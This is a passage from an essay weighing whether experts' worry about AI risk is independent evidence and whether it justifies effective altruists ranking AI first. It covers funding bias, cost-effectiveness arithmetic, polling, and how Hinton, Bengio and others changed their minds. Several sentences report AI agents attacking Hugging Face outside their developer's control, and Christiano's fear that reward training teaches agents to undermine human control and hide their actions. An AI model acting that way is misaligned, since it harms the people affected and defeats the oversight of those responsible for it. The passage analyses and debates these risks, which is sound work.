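The experts clearly didn't all reach their views independently. Goldman thought that such dependence was common in every field, since two people who never influence each other may both have learned from a third. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes wrote most of the early influential articles on AI risk, and that researchers and policymakers still use concepts they promoted, such as "alignment". Talking Points Memo observes that effective altruists and people in related circles are everywhere among both those building AI and those raising the alarm about it. When a company executive and an outside critic of his company both warn of extinction, they may be drawing on the same source. But a shared vocabulary doesn't prove that they copied their views,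 because a skeptic who checked the early arguments carefully would have learned the same words.

A better test is whether people in the field check one another's claims, and there is a little evidence that they often don't. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample was tiny, and Navaie coded it alone and did not compare it with other kinds of AI research, where replication may be just as rare. The finding also concerns technical results, whereas the case for danger rests mostly on argument. It still suggests outsiders should not assume that each new alignment paper has confirmed the ones before it.

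### Paying people to look, and paying for an answer

A donor can increase the number of worried experts without making any of them less reliable. Suppose that only 10% of experts examine the danger from AI, and that those who do have a 40% chance of becoming worried if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. If a donor then pays for fellowships and conferences that raise the share who examine it to 50%, there will be five times as many worried experts. But experts who examine the danger are still twice as likely to become worried if it is real as if it is not, so each worried expert is as strong evidence of the danger as before.

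Now suppose the donor's money makes people more inclined to worry whatever they find, because worried people get jobs and invitations. This can happen without anyone lying. If it adds 30 percentage points to both chances, an expert who examines the question has a 70% chance of worrying if the danger is real and a 50% chance if it is not. The ratio of the two chances falls from 2 to 1.4, as in the last row of the table.

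Funding can also mislead people by affecting which experts they hear from. If 50 of the unbiased experts described earlier examine the question and 10 become worried, someone who hears only from those 10 would raise a 1% estimate of the probability of danger to 91%. But 10 out of 50 is what one would expect if there were no danger. Each expert who looked and stayed calm has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, and the 50 opinions together lower the estimate to about 0.01%. A donor who introduces reporters only to the worried 10 therefore creates a false impression, even if all 10 are honest and well informed. A list of alarmed experts is weak evidence unless one also knows how many others looked and were not alarmed.

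Goldman cites a review of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Sponsors may have biased the findings, but companies may also have tested more promising drugs or left bad results unpublished. Whichever explanation is correct, a reader should trust the favorable company studies less.

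There is no comparable figure for AI safety, but Open Philanthropy paid for some challenges to its own view. In March 2023 it invited essays that might change its mind about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. According to Schukraft (2023), who ran the contest, it drew 135 entries, and the best won $50,000 each. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute because it wanted challenges to the worldview behind its grants. The Stanford Review later cited Hedley's work for that institute as part of its evidence of a plot.

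The contest shows that the funder wanted to hear objections, but it's weaker evidence that anyone could have changed its mind. Schukraft worried about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people who already shared the staff's basic outlook, and he feared that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone who argued in an unfamiliar style. A young researcher who concludes that the danger is remote can also win the $50,000 prize only once, which is a small incentive compared with the grants and jobs that someone who concludes it is serious can apply for over a career.

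Edwards took the funder's money without accepting its conclusion. In 2023, after ChatGPT and a rapid series of other AI models appeared, he conceded to the Post that there should be room to think about AI safety, but he still considered climate change the bigger threat. Asked whether AI could take over the computers it would need to end humanity, he said it was "not happening", because too many people would remain involved for the next 20 or 30 years. His colleague Luby seemed to find the arguments persuasive, but said that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. Two professors are too few to generalize from, but the grant plainly did not require either of them to be alarmed.

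### Fiction, ChatGPT and money on the other side

The movement's defenders can point out that films had made people familiar with rogue machines long before any donor funded a fellowship. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks effective altruists made the danger up. It is less effective against the weak version of the objection, which is about why the worry spread, because films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had been famous for decades without leading experts to sign statements about extinction. Fiction is also a shared source, so ten people who fear AI because they all saw the same film are no more independent than ten who all read Bostrom.

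ChatGPT explains the concern better than the movement's influence does. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction had driven hype and investment in AI. They proposed a simpler account, in which ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, and faster development then made more people worry. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral, but the timing supports its account. Open Philanthropy had been funding the field since 2016, and wide public concern came only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bankman-Fried, one of the community's richest donors, lost his fortune that same month. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had asked her colleagues why their study would matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023, but the community grew more influential instead.

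But timing can't explain why so much of the new worry was about extinction. People alarmed by ChatGPT could have concentrated on jobs, surveillance or racist algorithms, and many did. Timnit Gebru told the Post that talk of rogue AI had "hijacked" the conversation. Campos and Schiff think that timing and funding both mattered, since years of funding had put the field at the forefront of AI when the public began to pay attention. Two of the three events they list as amplifying concern in 2023 were public statements that AI safety nonprofits had organized: the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. The signers made their own decisions, and many had no connection to effective altruism, but the statements were worded by people who already worried about extinction.

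Critics of the movement have paid advocates too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump have backed well-funded political committees that label the AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of holding back American progress. Sacks has launched his own committee. Critics therefore can't consistently discount every alarmed researcher who took a grant while accepting reassurance from people with billions invested in AI, though this doesn't make the alarmed researchers any more independent. In Goldman's account, evidence of bias is a reason to favor one expert over another only when it is clearly stronger against one of them.

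Open Philanthropy's spokesman told the Post in 2023 that others were neglecting these risks partly because they seemed speculative, and compared its AI program to its work on pandemics before the coronavirus appeared. A funder who believes that others are overlooking a danger will naturally pay people to study and publicize it, whether or not the danger is real. The spending is therefore no sign of bad faith, but the resulting attention is also weak evidence that the danger is real.

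The origin of a belief also doesn't refute it. Smoking causes cancer even if a person first heard so from a charity's advertisement. The weak version of the objection is consistent with this, because it doesn't claim that the danger is unreal. In the worked example, someone who decides that all ten worried experts were repeating a source she had already taken into account should return to her original 1%, not go to zero. After that, she has to judge the arguments and the AI systems for herself.

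The movement's defenders would like to count the spread of concern about AI as an achievement, but they seldom mention that the more its money and recruiting spread that concern, the weaker the concern is as evidence that the danger is real. They cannot consistently cite the 2023 statement on extinction both as a result of effective altruists' spending and as independent proof that effective altruists were right.

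## The objection that attention to a problem does not make it a priority

If every researcher who now worries about AI had reached that view independently, after careful study and without payment from any donor, their agreement would be good evidence that AI is dangerous. It would still not show that effective altruists were right to rank AI among their top causes, because a ranking also depends on funding and on other problems, and AI experts have no special knowledge of either.

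1. Since 2023 many experts have said that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Their concern is evidence that the problem is important.
3. A cause deserves priority only if an extra dollar does more good there than elsewhere.
4. That depends on importance, but also on how much others already spend, how far more work would help, and what the other causes offer.
5. So expert concern cannot by itself show that AI deserved priority, or that it deserves priority now.

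The 2023 statement on extinction called AI risk a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but a person could sign it without any view on whether the next million dollars should go to AI safety or to malaria nets. Some members of the public did distinguish between whether AI is dangerous and how high it should rank. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* collects the reasons that survey respondents gave for rejecting the statement. One thought that the risks were worth considering, "but not to that extreme". Another wrote that the government had "other higher priority tasks". These respondents were mostly comparing the sizes of threats, not what an extra dollar would do about each.

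Machine learning researchers know how engineers train AI models and how the models fail, but they have no special knowledge of what it costs to prevent a death from malaria or to get a hen out of a cage. They do know something about tractability, since a researcher who has tried to make a model safe has some idea of whether more such work would help. But she may rate the danger high because she thinks nobody knows how to control a very capable system, which is also a reason to think the problem less tractable. To take an extreme example, Karnofsky thought in 2012 that a hundred brilliant reviewers would probably fail to make the Singularity Institute's imagined machine safe. If he was right, the danger was enormous and paying people to check the design was nearly useless. Two researchers who both call AI an extinction risk could therefore disagree about whether a donor should fund work on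 it.

### When money follows concern

For a rough calculation, the three tests reduce to

$$
\text{value of an extra dollar} = \frac{\text{importance} \times \text{tractability}}{\text{spending}}.
$$

Dividing by spending assumes that each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Suppose experts become alarmed about a problem, and a donor who hears them triples her estimate of its importance. The same alarm brings in other funders, and spending on the problem grows tenfold. If tractability stays the same, her next dollar does only 30% as much good as before. Tractability would have to more than triple to make up the difference.

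The size of that drop depends on how fast returns diminish. If the good done grew with the square root of spending, a tenfold increase in spending would cut the value of an extra dollar by a factor of only about 3.2, and her next dollar would do 95% as much good as before. Nobody has measured which curve fits AI safety. But spending has no fixed limit, while confirmation can increase the importance of a problem only so much. Someone who gave a 10% chance that a danger was real can raise that estimate to 100% at most, so the problem can become no more than ten times as important unless she also decides that the harm would be worse than she had thought.

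The next example compares two causes that would be equally large and equally tractable if both were real. One is certainly real, and funders spend $1 billion a year on it. The other has a 10% chance of being real, and funders spend $10 million a year on it. The doubtful cause has a tenth of the expected importance and a hundredth of the spending, so an extra dollar is expected to do ten times as much good there. The table shows what happens to the doubtful cause after that.

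| Cause | Chance that it is real | Yearly spending | Value of an extra dollar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Certain cause | 100% | $1 billion | 1 |
| Doubtful cause at first | 10% | $10 million | 10 |
| Doubtful cause just after confirmation | 100% | $10 million | 100 |
| Doubtful cause after funders respond | 100% | $2 billion | 0.5 |

Giving to the doubtful cause at the start was a good decision, and would have been even if the danger had turned out to be imaginary. Effective altruists' early focus on AI could likewise have been right without later confirmation. The case for giving was strongest after everyone agreed that the danger was real but before the $2 billion arrived. A donor who comes after that money would do better to give to the other cause, even though everyone still agrees about the danger. So expert alarm doesn't show that a cause has become a worse use of donations, because that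 depends on how quickly funding follows.

The formula is least reliable when spending is close to zero. It makes the first dollar almost infinitely valuable, but a field with no organizations may have nobody competent to spend it. When one field receives a hundred times as much money as another, an extra dollar in the smaller field probably achieves less than a hundred times as much.

The objection is also stronger against AI's present rank than against early prioritization. People spent little on AI risk in 2014, and later expert concern doesn't change that. If someone who thought the danger had a 1% chance of being real now accepts 10%, she should multiply her estimate of what a 2014 dollar could have achieved by ten. So expert concern supports the early choice, to the extent that it is good evidence. But it doesn't establish whether anything the field could have funded in those years would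 have reduced the danger.

### Does a higher risk make reducing it more valuable?

Some effective altruists would say there is hardly any need to compare AI with other causes, because the future is so large. Riley Harris explains in *Summary* that they think making extinction even slightly less likely would be by far the best use of limited resources, ahead of work on poverty or global health. On that view, an expert who persuades a donor that the risk is real and reducible has more or less settled which cause should come first.

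David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think humanity faces high levels of existential risk should usually value reducing it less, contrary to what most people expect. A shorter version for general readers, with the same title, starts from Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with a war that kills everyone. Survivors of the first war would probably rebuild civilization. Extinction is so much worse because everything that would have come later is lost, and the value of that future depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted.

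A simple model shows how the argument works. Let each century that humanity survives be worth one unit, and let $r$ be the chance of extinction in every century. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected number of centuries, counting this one, is

$$
1 + (1-r) + (1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{r}.
$$

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ lowers the chance of extinction by $f \times r$, so the expected gain is

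$$
f r \times \frac{1}{r} = f.
$$

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life whether the risk is 1% or 20%, because a higher risk leaves more to remove now but a shorter future to protect. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth one century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than the $10^{52}$ lives in the calculation that Matthews attacked. If a donor's money instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, the donation is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point is worth a whole century when the risk is 1%, but a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

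The result changes if the risk is high now but will soon become very low, an idea philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis.

| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Centuries gained by cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 1% | 2 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 20 |

Thorstad considers this hypothesis the best way to reconcile a high risk with an astronomical payoff, but in *High risk, low reward* he finds it poorly supported. He accepts that reducing existential risk may still be valuable. AI researchers' concern doesn't support the hypothesis, because their alarm is about the coming decades and isn't evidence that later centuries will be safe.

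*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, offers a good reply based on uncertainty. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years. In the model above, the time of perils can matter even to someone who doubts it. If she gives it a 10% chance, with later risk at 0.1% a century, and otherwise expects a constant 20%, the expected gain from a one-tenth cut is about 2.1 centuries. That is 21 times the gain if she were sure the risk would stay at 20%. The critique also questions how high a constant risk would be. It cites a figure of 0.1% a year, which it traces to Nicholas Stern, and notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year humanity could expect to last 1,000 years, and at 0.01% it could expect 10,000. Someone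 who finds the two figures equally credible should expect 5,500 years, more than five times as long as at the higher risk.

This reply makes reducing the risk very valuable again, but almost all of that value comes from a scenario that the person considers unlikely. Matthews distrusted this kind of reasoning in 2015, and a better estimate of the risk from AI does not address his reason for distrusting it. The reply also supports work on other threats that could end humanity, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, as much as it supports work on AI, so it cannot show that AI should come first.

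The case for prioritizing AI risk does not have to rest on future generations, however. If a malaria charity saves a life for every $5,000, $1 million saves 200 people. With 8 billion people alive, $1 million spent on AI risk would save as many people in expectation if it lowered the probability of everyone's death by one in 40 million. If the risk started at 5%, that means removing one two-millionth of it. A person could think that achievable without caring about anyone not yet born, so Thorstad's challenge is less damaging to the early bet than it first appears. But nobody can measure a change that small. If experts convince a donor that the risk is 10% and not 5%, her money has to remove only half as large a share of it. That matters little when she can't tell whether the money removes a thousandth of the risk or a billionth, or adds to it.

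### Other harms from AI

Some critics think that AI deserves a great deal of attention but that effective altruists directed that attention to the wrong dangers. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how AI systems affect people's rights, argued this in a 2025 position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. The organization says it takes long-term risks seriously, so its disagreement with effective altruists is mainly about priority. It wants more work on the harms of systems already in use, such as algorithmic discrimination, election misinformation, poor conditions for the workers who train AI, and the spread of data centers into European communities.

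The paper makes three criticisms of how effective altruists choose priorities. First, they assume superhuman AI will arrive and ask how to make it safe, which leaves little room to ask whether anyone should build it. Second, they express personal guesses as probabilities. A coin has a known frequency of heads, but nothing like AI takeover has happened before, so a survey of AI scientists can only collect opinions. Third, their calculations favor harms that are easy to multiply. Extinction is assigned a very large number while a violation of someone's dignity is assigned none, so dignity ranks low before anyone has argued that it matters less.

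These are fair criticisms of a calculation that counts trillions of future lives, but they apply less well to the movement's conduct. Müller and Spielkamp think such a framework is designed to override every present concern, but most of the movement's recorded grants between 2012 and 2022 went to global health. The criticisms also don't apply to the malaria comparison above, which counts only people alive today, although that comparison too depends on a guess about probability.

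Müller and Spielkamp's best argument rests on the movement's own standards. They describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, and weakened democracies fail to coordinate against threats to their existence. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and say it gets far less attention from people focused on the long term. If they are right, work on accountability might be a neglected way to reduce existential risk. But they acknowledge that the claim of bias needs empirical research, and they don't estimate how much others spend on accountability or what more spending would achieve. The objection in this section therefore applies to them as well, because showing that a harm is real and present does not show that an extra dollar does the most good there.

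They also argue that worry about superintelligence suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten anyone's near-term profits. That argument was more plausible in 2025 than a year later. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI and California's attorney general served it with an investigative subpoena, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, thezvi. The attack was both a present harm and a case of AI systems acting outside their developer's control. In a statement to a Senate hearing on rogue AI, a safety researcher called for prompt incident reports and real legal liability, which accountability campaigners could also support. The two camps compete for research grants and journalists' time, but much less over laws like these.

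### What voters believe and what they rank first

American public opinion shows that people can believe in a danger without making it a priority. In autumn 2026 the pollster David Shor reported that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". He placed AI 22nd out of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime. These figures come from posts reprinted in thezvi, and the survival question was weak because someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 2% could reasonably agree that AI "could" pose a threat.

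A poll with a more demanding question found the same gap. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran in late May and early June. While 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked two other issues higher.

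This would be hard to explain as a considered judgment about where effort does most good. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by Shor's firm, supports him. In March 2026, 79% of respondents worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, while 56% worried that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year. The presentation also shows how fast salience can change. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in January, even though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year, and Shor said its salience increased as much in one week that autumn as in the whole previous year.

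AI was still not among voters' top issues when Americans voted in November. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, which put AI 11th of 16 issues. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that just 1% of voters chose AI when asked after the election what had driven their vote, the lowest share for any option. The two results are compatible, because a voter can call many issues very important but name only one as decisive. Voters did, however, oppose data centers near their homes. The side opposing data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of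 voters opposed building them in their own community.

The 64% and the 22nd place don't show what an extra dollar would achieve, so it is a mistake to argue from public alarm that AI risk is a priority, or from public indifference that it isn't. A low rank may even be a reason to give. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, defines an issue's salience as its place among the problems the public thinks important, and notes that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on low-salience issues. A danger that most people believe in but few vote on can remain neglected for a long time.

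### How effective altruists have responded

William MacAskill largely accepts the point about neglectedness. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, from October 2025, he advises newcomers to look beyond AI safety, partly because the field now attracts recruits easily. Training fellowships bring in a steady supply of people, and some employers offer new technical staff about $1 million a year, including equity. People with ordinary career ambitions will fill many of those posts without help from a philanthropic movement.

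MacAskill's list of neglected areas includes the welfare of AI systems, the character that companies give them, persuasion by AI, the governance of space, and the risk that a small group could use AI to seize power. He compares the state of these areas to that of AI takeover risk in about 2014. He would like perhaps 15% of people in the movement to work mainly outside its established causes for now, rising to 30% or more. Because these fields hardly exist yet, there are few organizations to join, so he expects most people to take other jobs at first and move into them once others have built them up.

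He admits that someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely may find his main arguments weak, since almost nothing else would matter to them, though he adds that several people with higher estimates than his agree with him to some degree. He also reports the argument that people from the movement should stay in AI safety because they are much more useful there than other researchers. He says he can't share many of the examples behind this argument, so readers have little way to check it. Nearly all the areas he adds depend on AI transforming the world soon. His proposal would spread people across more areas within AI while leaving existing work on global health and animals in place. He does not compare an extra dollar for any of the new areas with an extra dollar for malaria nets.

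Judging by spending, he seems right about how much has changed. The whole field spent about $1.75 million in 2014. By 2023, Open Philanthropy alone had given $336 million to AI safety research, according to a tally that Müller and Spielkamp cite. Spread over the eight years from 2016 to 2023, that would be $42 million a year, or 24 times the field's 2014 total. The $336 million excludes Open Philanthropy's later grants and newer sources such as Britain's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropists fund jointly. MacAskill expects new donations in the billions of dollars as the value of AI companies rises, though not all of that will go to AI risk.

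A donor who thought in 2014 that the danger had a 10% chance of being real, and is now certain of it, has raised her estimate of its importance tenfold. Spending has grown at least 24-fold, so by the simple formula an extra dollar does less than half as much good as it did then if the work is no more tractable. To do as much good as before, the work would have to be at least 2.4 times as tractable. It may be, because researchers can now run experiments on capable systems that did not exist in 2014. Even a dollar that does half as much good as before could still do more than a dollar spent elsewhere, if AI risk started far ahead of other causes.

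To find out, someone would have to compare the causes again using current figures. MacAskill says that very few people in the movement now do this work, because most are busy with the problems they have already chosen. AI's present rank may therefore depend heavily on comparisons made when the whole field spent a few million dollars a year.

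## How leading researchers came to be worried

Expert concern can't settle how AI should rank among causes, but it may still support the claim that AI is dangerous. How strongly it does so depends on how each expert became concerned. Concern is stronger evidence when it comes from a researcher who dismissed the argument for years, until developments in her own field surprised her, than when it comes from one who encountered it in a donor-funded reading group. Several of the best-known researchers have publicly described changing their minds. Their accounts need some discounting, because people remember such changes imperfectly and few like to admit that they followed a crowd, but they are better evidence than a list of signatures.

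### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He later won a Nobel Prize in Physics. His views on AI changed most on how soon the danger would arrive. By his own account, he used to think that an AI catastrophe was 30 to 50 years away. He later said 10 to 20 years, and in September 2026 he said it might be 10 or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese report of a BBC interview.

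Hinton changed his mind after comparing computers with brains. In 2022 Google and OpenAI were building language models from much more data than before, and he began to suspect that these systems were in some ways better than the brain. He explained why in a talk in Cambridge in May 2023, which Bengio summarized in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Computers calculate exactly, and copies of a model can share what they have learned over very fast connections, whereas human speech carries about 39 bits a second. A machine that learned only as well as a brain would soon know far more than any person, because it could pool the experience of all its copies.

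This argument is about learning and hardware, Hinton's own subjects, and has no obvious source in effective altruism. It supports the capability claim but doesn't show what such a machine would do. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he talked a lot about what people would do with it. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that Hinton regretted his life's work because it is hard to stop bad actors from misusing it. In interviews quoted by Fast Company Middle East, he gave manipulated elections and violence as examples, and said that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but soon might be.

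Hinton almost certainly knew about the older worry about losing control of AI. His former student Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist at OpenAI, and researchers with ties to the AI safety movement had helped found the company. But his knowing the argument doesn't show that he got his opinion from the people who made it.

Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak out, saying he could not discuss AI safety freely while the company paid him. He was 75 and his reputation was already established, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. His resignation is still good evidence that he meant what he said, though he could be sincere and mistaken.

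His best-known remark came on September 9, 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him whether he put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%, and he said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". In the rest of his answer, reported in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume a figure as low as 1%.

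Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure for the risk from AI was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied in The Guardian in October, in an interview covered by DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. He said he gives a number to convey how serious the risk is, not to make a forecast. His example was a car that people won't get into if they hear it has a 10% chance of rolling over. In the same interview he put the risk at 10% to 20% over the next few decades. DoNews notes that he was already saying about 10% in 2023.

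Hinton's estimate has barely moved in three years, even though he came to expect the danger sooner and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an event he described as science fiction come true. If he had calculated the probability, it would probably have moved more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observes that inside AI labs a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and Hinton seems to use his number this way. That makes it a poor guide to the size of the danger, though his concern is still good evidence that the danger is serious.

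### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio has written more about how he changed his mind than any other leading researcher. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about how a machine with a badly specified goal could do great harm. Bengio says he understood the argument but still believed that AI research was good for the world on balance. He thought existential dangers deserved some attention but would matter only in the distant future, since human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to be frightening. He also expected future systems to be so different from current ones that safeguards for them would be hard to design. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that by then he had read several books and talked to people about AI safety, and still "didn't take it seriously".

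When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be. GPT-4, released the following March, was clearly better at deliberate reasoning. He had argued in his own papers that current methods lacked some ingredient needed for such reasoning, and had spent over two years trying to supply it. Yet OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and just used more computing power and more or better data. Bengio cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told the US Senate that Hinton and LeCun had also revised their estimates.

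His case shows that a person can know the movement's argument for years without accepting it. ChatGPT persuaded him after the movement's books and conversations had failed to. But he already knew the argument by then, and he might have drawn a different conclusion from ChatGPT if he had never read Russell.

Bengio's own method for estimating the risk helps to separate what ChatGPT taught him from what he took from others. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, he asks readers for four probabilities:

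- $P_A$, that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford;
- $P_B$, that someone will then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal;
- $P_C$, that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned;
- $P_D$, that existing defenses will protect us anyway.

The chance of catastrophe is then roughly

$$
P_A \times \left[1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\right] \times (1-P_D).
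$$

Suppose someone puts $P_B$ and $P_C$ at 50% each and $P_D$ at 80%. If ChatGPT leads her to raise $P_A$ from 5% to 50%, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises tenfold, from 0.75% to 7.5%, though she has learned nothing new about whether people would misuse such a machine or lose control of it. Bengio's change of mind began in much the same way. He learned something about capability, and the danger became urgent to him because he already knew an argument that connected the two.

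He later looked into that connection by reading more about AI safety during 2023, and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. The movement's donors had done much to build the body of research he was using. In his essay, he thanks 15 people by name, including the AI safety researchers David Krueger and Sören Mindermann, but he doesn't say that his students persuaded him.

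Bengio also admits that emotion influenced his change of mind. In the later talk he said he took the risk seriously only when he thought his children and grandchild might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. His fear for them isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, but Bengio thinks emotion had misled him in the other direction before 2023, because scientists want to believe their work does good and so ignore signs that it may not. Anyone who discounts his alarm because emotion influenced it should also discount the calm of researchers whose life's work is building AI.

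Becoming worried about AI was psychologically hard for Yoshua Bengio. He told Time, in *Yoshua Bengio*, that it was like learning you had been building a bomb when you thought you had been acting well all your life. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he writes that people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject draws attention away from present harms. His career did not suffer, and he went on to chair an international scientific report on AI safety that involved 30 countries.

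In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio explained why he had signed the pause letter of March 2023 and said that he disagreed with much of what longtermists had written about existential risk. He thinks that risks become more uncertain the further ahead they lie, and that nobody should put aside the suffering of people alive today. His testimony therefore supports the danger claim but counts against a common argument for the priority claim.

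### Stuart Russell, Seth Lazar and Paul Christiano

Russell was worried by 2014, eight years before ChatGPT and before Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he argues that the danger comes from giving machines fixed objectives, as engineers normally do. People can't state everything they want, so the objective leaves things out, and a very capable machine pursuing it on a global scale will do harm that nobody foresaw. He gives the example of social media algorithms, which already learn to get more clicks by changing what their users prefer.

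Yudkowsky and Bostrom made much the same argument before Russell did, and Russell credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a detailed case for taking the risk seriously. But Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and was well placed to find a mistake in the argument, so his agreement is stronger evidence than that of a reader who could not have checked it. Open Philanthropy helped fund his research center at Berkeley after he was already worried.

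Russell also made the argument respectable. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander wrote that *Human Compatible* kept all the strange material about superintelligence and was still a "bizarrely normal, respectable book". Bengio learned the argument from that book, so he could have absorbed some of Bostrom's reasoning without reading anything by an effective altruist. When Bostrom, Russell and Bengio agree about misspecified goals, they may be repeating a single line of thought that two of them have checked.

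Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, used to argue for focusing on AI's immediate harms, and thought the industry might never build systems powerful enough to damage civilization by themselves. In September 2026 he said his confidence in this had been shaken, according to Reporter.gr, a Greek outlet that carried the Washington Post's interview. Models that reason through problems had appeared, and then, in late 2025, agents that can operate a computer finally began to work well and researchers started to discuss AI that could build better versions of itself. Lazar now thinks unruly agents acting on their own could cause chaos within a year or two, though predicting human extinction still seems to him to go too far.

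Lazar's testimony is valuable because he had publicly resisted the movement's conclusion and had nothing obvious to gain by moving toward it. The only apparent drawback for him was the embarrassment of doubting his earlier position. He also cites AI systems that anyone can examine. But he supports only the claim that AI agents could soon do serious damage, not the claim about extinction, which was the movement's main reason for ranking AI so high.

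Paul Christiano is more alarmed, but his alarm is much weaker evidence of outside agreement because he has worked on AI alignment in the movement's circles for about a decade and founded the research center where METR began. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that AI systems may soon automate AI research, which he thinks could take from several months to several years. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano expects six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also fears that training by trial and reward may teach agents to undermine human control and hide what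 they are doing.

Christiano had long expected a gradual and manageable transition, so he wasn't just repeating an old prediction. He had been the optimist in a worried group, and his turn to pessimism gives outsiders some evidence about recent events, but not about whether the group's shared assumptions are sound. He also made no visible sacrifice by giving the warning, since he published it as he took up a seat on the board.

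### The dissent of Yann LeCun and Sara Hooker

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has seen the same progress and is not alarmed. He argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack a model of the physical world that they could use to plan. He has since left Meta to found a company that is developing the alternative he favors, so he stands to profit if he is right, just as many worried researchers at frontier labs stand to profit if their own approach succeeds. The recent success of AI agents at programming makes his view harder to defend but doesn't refute it, because a method can improve a great deal and still fall short of human-level intelligence.

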